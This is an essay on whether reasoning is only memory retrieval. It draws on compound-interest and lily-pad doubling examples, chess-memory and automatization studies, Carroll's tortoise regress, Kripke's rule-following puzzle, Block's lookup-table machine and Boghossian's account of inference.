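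Suppose someone has to work out what a deposit of 700 will be worth after three years at 20 per cent interest. She remembers that each year multiplies the balance by 1.2, and she knows her times tables. She gets 840, then 1,008, then 1,209.60. She had never stored 1,209.60, so she can't have retrieved it. She hadn't stored the starting amount of 700 either, because she read it in the question.

A person who remembers that ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024 can answer that question from memory alone. Remembering a rule for compound interest is not enough to produce an answer, because the person must still recognize that the rule fits the problem, put in the deposit, the rate and the length of time, and carry out the steps. Even someone who learned the rule years ago has to do this work for a new deposit.

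The claim about retrieval therefore has two readings. It may mean that using something learned always includes some retrieval. That is true, but it shows only that reasoning includes retrieval, which hardly anyone would dispute. Or it may mean that using something learned involves nothing except retrieval. The conclusion that reasoning is only retrieval depends on this stronger reading, and the deposit appears to be a counterexample to it.

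Someone who thinks reasoning is only retrieval can answer that applying a rule is itself a set of learned habits. The solver has learned to treat 700 as the starting amount when she reads "a deposit of 700", and to recall 84 when she sees 7 × 12. On this view, reasoning is a chain of small retrievals, each triggering the next. Research on experts supports this idea.

### Intuition as recognition

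Herbert Simon, who studied both human problem solving and computer programs, thought that expert intuition was a form of memory. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, he imagines a cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly and says she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. In Simon's account, something in the situation acts as a cue that gives her access to information in memory, and this information supplies the answer. She can't describe the process, just as people can recognise a friend without being able to list the features they recognised.

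Simon modelled this with productions, which are stored instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A doctor's productions might link a set of symptoms to a diagnosis, and the diagnosis to a treatment. For the lily pads, a production could be:

if a patch doubles every day, fills the lake on day T, and the question is when it filled half, answer T − 1

This production doesn't mention 48 or 47. It works for any lake because its condition contains a blank that is filled in from the problem. A person or program with a collection of productions can therefore handle problems they have never seen. Simon describes a program called ZBIE that learned words and grammar from simple sentences paired with diagrams, then wrote correct sentences about new scenes of familiar objects.

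Simon's evidence is that programs of this kind can do the tasks and go through much the same steps as people. A working program shows that a mechanism is sufficient for a task, though people may still do it differently. Simon also did not claim that all thinking is recognition. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once chooses moves almost entirely by recognition. In a tournament, the same master spends a good deal of time analysing what might follow each move. The master plays only a little worse in the quick games, which suggests that most, but not all, of the master's skill comes from recognition.

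### What a chess master remembers

The best-known evidence comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

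Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to recognizing familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns, rather than simply to a better memory. A player who already knows a group only has to remember a label for it. To identify the chunks, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between the placement of one piece and the next, and treated a gap of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. The master also recalled more chunks, which Chase and Simon had not expected.

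A further test, using nine positions from a puzzle book, matters a great deal for the argument that reasoning is only retrieval. The chess master recognised four of the games. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those positions and 79 per cent in the other five. Knowing the whole position hardly helped, because the familiar parts were enough. If arithmetic works the same way, people could use memory to produce answers they have never memorised.

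The study tested only three people, and later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random positions. Rebuilding a position is also a different task from choosing a move. The evidence linking the two comes partly from earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but start with better ones. The memory test may also have involved some reasoning. After placing the groups they remembered, the players often seemed to work out where the remaining pieces should be, and the master did this most.

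### How practice replaces counting

Chase and Simon tested chess masters who already had years of practice, whereas Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, followed people while they practised a new skill. They judged whether sums such as A + 2 = C were true. This one is true because C is two letters after A. Beginners counted through the alphabet, and each extra letter took them 400 to 500 milliseconds.

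In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves a separate trace in memory. When the problem comes up again, all its traces race against the counting method, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. More practice means more traces, so the fastest of them tends to be faster. If each trace took between one and two seconds at random, for example, the winner would take 1.5 seconds on average with one trace, 1.25 with three and 1.1 with nine. The gains shrink, as they do in most skills. Logan describes them with the formula

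time = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of times the person has seen the problem, a is the time that no amount of practice can remove, b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how fast people learn. For true sums that added 2, the fitted values are a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. The time falls from about 2.4 seconds at the first presentation to 0.9 at the seventy-second.

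Participants practised on ten letters for twelve sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so they had evidently stopped counting. Some had made up memory aids for the hardest sums. Logan, as a trial participant, remembered G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan". In a thirteenth session, the participants used letters from the other half of the alphabet and slowed down a great deal. Each extra letter again took about 400 milliseconds.

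With the practised sums, retrieval clearly replaced calculation. Someone who has often answered questions about doubling could likewise stop calculating without noticing. But the results with unfamiliar letters count against the argument that reasoning is only retrieval. When people had no answer in memory, they went back to calculating, which they had remained able to do, and the response times show that the two processes work differently. Logan's theory depends on the distinction between retrieving a solution and computing one, which the argument would remove.

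A defender of the retrieval view can point out that counting also consists of retrievals, since B brings C to mind and C brings D. Each letter is retrieved this way, but the person must also keep track of how many letters have gone by and stop after five, and the habit of saying K after J is the same whether or not it is time to stop. Doubling a number 63 times, as the chessboard requires, raises the same difficulty. A production could also handle the stopping, so this difficulty does not refute the retrieval view. But the stored material then includes instructions that control other instructions, which is very different from remembering an answer.

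### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, wrote a short comic dialogue in 1895 that bears on whether stored material can ever be enough. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a response in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat the piece as a classic. In Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the example is a triangle from Euclid. The lily pads work just as well:

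(A) A patch that doubles every day covered half as much the day before.

(B) This patch doubles every day and covered the whole lake on day 48.

(Z) This patch covered half the lake on day 47.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force the conclusion by logic. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept something further:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles needs another statement, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then another after that. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

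If reasoning were only retrieving stored statements, a person could retrieve every line in the notebook and never conclude that the lake was half covered on day 47. Another statement would give the person more to reason from, but they would still have to draw the conclusion. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* reports that the philosopher Peter Winch took this to mean that learning to infer is learning to do something. Logicians make a related distinction between axioms, which are statements, and rules of inference, which permit a step from some statements to another. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* presents Carroll's dialogue as a proof that axioms alone are not enough.

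Carroll's regress defeats the idea that reasoning is retrieving statements, but reasoning might still be reduced to memory if memory also holds procedures and reasoning consists of running them. Each of Simon's productions is such a procedure. When its condition holds, its action follows without a further statement to authorise it, so the regress does not defeat this version of the argument.

That reply makes the argument's conclusion true by stretching the word "retrieval". A person can recite a recipe without cooking, and a computer can print a program without running it. Reciting and printing are retrieval in the ordinary sense, but cooking and running the program are something more. A defender who calls all of them retrieval will need a new word for what cooking adds to reciting the recipe.

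### Kripke and the next doubling

Procedures raise the problem of how a person's limited past can determine what they should do in a new case. Saul Kripke describes this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you had always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should now say 5. All your past sums fit both rules, so they can't show which one you were following.

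The same thing can happen with doubling. Imagine a girl who has filled in the chessboard up to the eleventh square, which holds 1,024 grains, and has never doubled anything larger than 512. Her work fits doubling, the rule she thinks she has learned, but it also fits a rule one could call "quoubling", which means doubling any number up to 512 and adding 512 to any larger number.

| Square | Doubling | Quoubling |
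|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 512 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| 13 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 64 | about 9.2 quintillion | 28,160 |

From the eleventh square on, quoubling is linear growth. The girl's stored cases don't include the twelfth square, so if her memory held nothing else, she would have no more reason to write 2,048 than 1,536. The defender will say that she stored a rule, perhaps as "add the number to itself". The sceptic then asks what she meant by "add", since her past additions also fit many rules.

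One reply to the sceptic is that she is disposed to write 2,048, because her brain is in a state that will produce that answer even if the past cases also fit other rules. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry when numbers get long, she is disposed to write a figure that we would still want to call wrong. Her disposition therefore doesn't answer the sceptic, who asked what she ought to write, given what she meant.

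Another reply is that doubling is the simpler rule. Simplicity is a good reason for an observer to bet on doubling, but the reply assumes there is a fact about which rule she follows, which is what the sceptic doubts. Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for such a fact inside one person. We say the girl means doubling because her answers agree with those of other people who use the word, and they would correct her if she wrote 1,536.

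This objection shows that a list of past cases can't by itself account for a correct answer to a new one. But if nothing about the girl determines whether she stored doubling or quoubling, nothing about her determines which one she reasoned with either. The objection is therefore less useful against the reducing argument than it first appears, and anyone who uses Kripke's puzzle to defend reasoning has to solve it first.

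### A table with ten million answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses, and not only on which responses it can give. To support this, he imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

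Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and his brilliant moves don't show how well he can play.

A table for compound growth is much smaller. Suppose it covers 1,000 starting amounts, 100 rates and 100 lengths of time. It needs

1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10,000,000 entries

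Reading them at one a second would take nearly four months without sleep, while the rule for exponential growth takes one line.

The table gives the same answers as the rule within its range, so no one can tell them apart by asking questions in that range. Extending the table by one period requires 100,000 new entries, and adding a yearly deposit with 100 possible sizes raises the total to a billion. The rule needs no change for the extra period and only a small one for the deposits.

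The table of stored answers can be smaller, because doubling the starting amount always doubles the result. A person could store 10,000 growth factors, one for each combination of rate and time, and multiply the relevant one by the starting amount. Or they could store only the 100 yearly multipliers and multiply repeatedly. Each reduction in what is stored adds some calculation. A person may be anywhere between recalling a stored answer and applying a short rule that takes a lot of calculation.

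If reasoning were only retrieval, someone with a complete table of answers about compounding would be a perfect reasoner about it. Most people would say that this person isn't reasoning about compounding at all, so retrieving answers can't be enough. A defender of the retrieval view could reply that people retrieve rules, not ten million answers. That is surely right, but it relies on the difference between a stored answer and a stored rule, which was treated as unimportant in the argument that reasoning is only retrieval.

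People often object that Block's machine could never exist. Block estimates that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because one imaginable exception is enough to refute the definition of intelligence he is attacking. Allen Newell and Simon had suggested that the task of intelligence is to prevent this kind of exponential explosion. Block replies that anyone who adds that requirement already accepts that the inner process matters.

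The size of the table matters more for real people than it does in Block's argument. Somebody who had memorised 1,000 entries from the compound growth table would know the answer to only one in 10,000 randomly chosen questions. One right answer to such a question is therefore strong evidence that the person didn't recall it whole. As with changed-number puzzles, they may still have remembered the one-line rule, with or without understanding it, since even a pocket calculator can apply it.

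### Taking the facts to support the answer

So a procedure can run without anyone reasoning, and to explain what is missing, a philosopher has to look at how a person gets from the facts to the answer. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained in the night. He knows that rain makes the streets wet, concludes that they are wet, and chooses his shoes accordingly. The inference takes no effort, but it is conscious and he is the one who makes it. Boghossian calls it System 1.5 because it falls between the fast and slow kinds of thinking that Kahneman described.

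Boghossian proposes that a person who infers something takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that. This requirement, known as the Taking Condition, separates inference from mere association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a gloomy man who thinks "but there is so much suffering in the world" whenever he notices that he is having fun. One thought reliably brings on the other, and the content of the thoughts matters, but he doesn't treat his fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering. Similarly, the words "lily pads" might make someone think of 47 even if they don't treat the daily doubling as a reason for that answer.

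Carroll's regress also threatens this proposal. If the man has to believe that the premises support the conclusion, he may need a further inference to conclude from that belief that the streets are wet. Boghossian answers with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The player acts on this general intention without working anything out. In basic cases, people also don't need to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because they can simply see it.

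The condition has several critics. Wright (2012) thinks that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes that a good theory of inference should instead explain why it is absurd to draw a conclusion while denying that it follows. An example would be saying "the patch doubles daily, so it covered half the lake on day 47, but that doesn't follow". Hlobil compares this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about why it is absurd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it".

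Others think the condition is too demanding for simple minds. Hilary Kornblith's example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest. It stops doing so for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning, since the bird combines what it sees with what it has learned. Boghossian does not, because he is interested in a kind of inference for which we can hold someone responsible. But he does want to include children. A boy who sees a girl's bicycle against a tree may conclude that she is hiding behind a different tree, though he may be too young to think about premises and support. Boghossian has to say that the boy tacitly takes his premises to support his conclusion.

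The account has to make the same move for quick adult inferences, and this is its least convincing part. If nobody is aware of the taking, we need some other way to know that it occurs. Without one, a man who infers that the streets are wet differs only in name from a man who merely thinks of wet streets after rain.

### Saying what would change

One way to test whether a right answer came from reasoning or memory is to ask what the person would conclude if the facts were different. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), argues that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened under other conditions. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding as a group of abilities, including putting an explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ.

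On these accounts, someone who understands why the lake was half covered on day 47 should be able to fill in most of this table:

| Change to the lily-pad problem | Lake half covered |
|---|---|
| The lake is twice as large | Day 48 |
| The patch starts at twice the size | Day 46 |
| Both the lake and the starting patch are twice as large | Day 47 |
| Someone removes half the patch on day 40 | Day 48 |
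| The patch doubles every two days and still fills the lake on day 48 | Day 46 |

Answering these questions takes more than putting a new number into the old rule. A person who knows only that the lake is half full the day before it is full must first work out when a larger lake would be full. The third row is useful because the answer stays the same, and knowing which facts make no difference is also part of understanding.

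Block's machine could pass the test, because a big enough table could contain all these answers. A person might also fail it through a simple mistake, such as mixing up the days. And the test may demand too much if the question is only whether somebody reasoned, because understanding an answer and having reasoned to it often go together but can occur separately. A student who writes the puzzle as an equation and solves it has worked out the answer step by step from the facts of the problem, even if the student couldn't say how a larger lake would change the answer.

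### Whether a fast, trained answer can be reasoned

People can give correct answers within seconds, and they do so more often with practice. Speed is a poor reason to deny that these answers involve reasoning. Someone who sees rain and concludes that the streets are wet is surely reasoning, even though the conclusion comes instantly.

Whether a practised answer shows reasoning depends largely on what the person learned from practice. Someone who has memorised 47 and says it on hearing about lily pads has not reasoned this time. Someone who has practised on many lakes, and immediately says 30 when the lake is full on day 31, has used a fact from the problem, but the word "lake" may have triggered a habit of subtracting one. One check is to ask about a patch that starts from nothing, grows by the same area every day and fills the lake on day 31, so that it covers half the lake midway through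 the period. If they still say 30, they weren't responding to the doubling, which was the only thing that made 30 right in the earlier problem. If they notice the difference, they were at least guided by the fact that supports the answer, which is roughly what Boghossian requires, and they can fairly claim to have reasoned both times.

A remembered answer can also rest on earlier reasoning. A mathematician who proved a theorem ten years ago may now recall only the result, but few people would call the belief unreasoned. Similarly, Logan's participants retrieved their answers in the twelfth session, but they had once counted out many of those sums and could still have checked them by counting.

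Sometimes there may be no useful way to decide whether a right answer came from memory or calculation. In Logan's theory, the two run at the same time and the first to finish supplies the answer. If that is right, a practised person who answers 47 to the lily-pad problem may have started both, and either would have produced the same answer.
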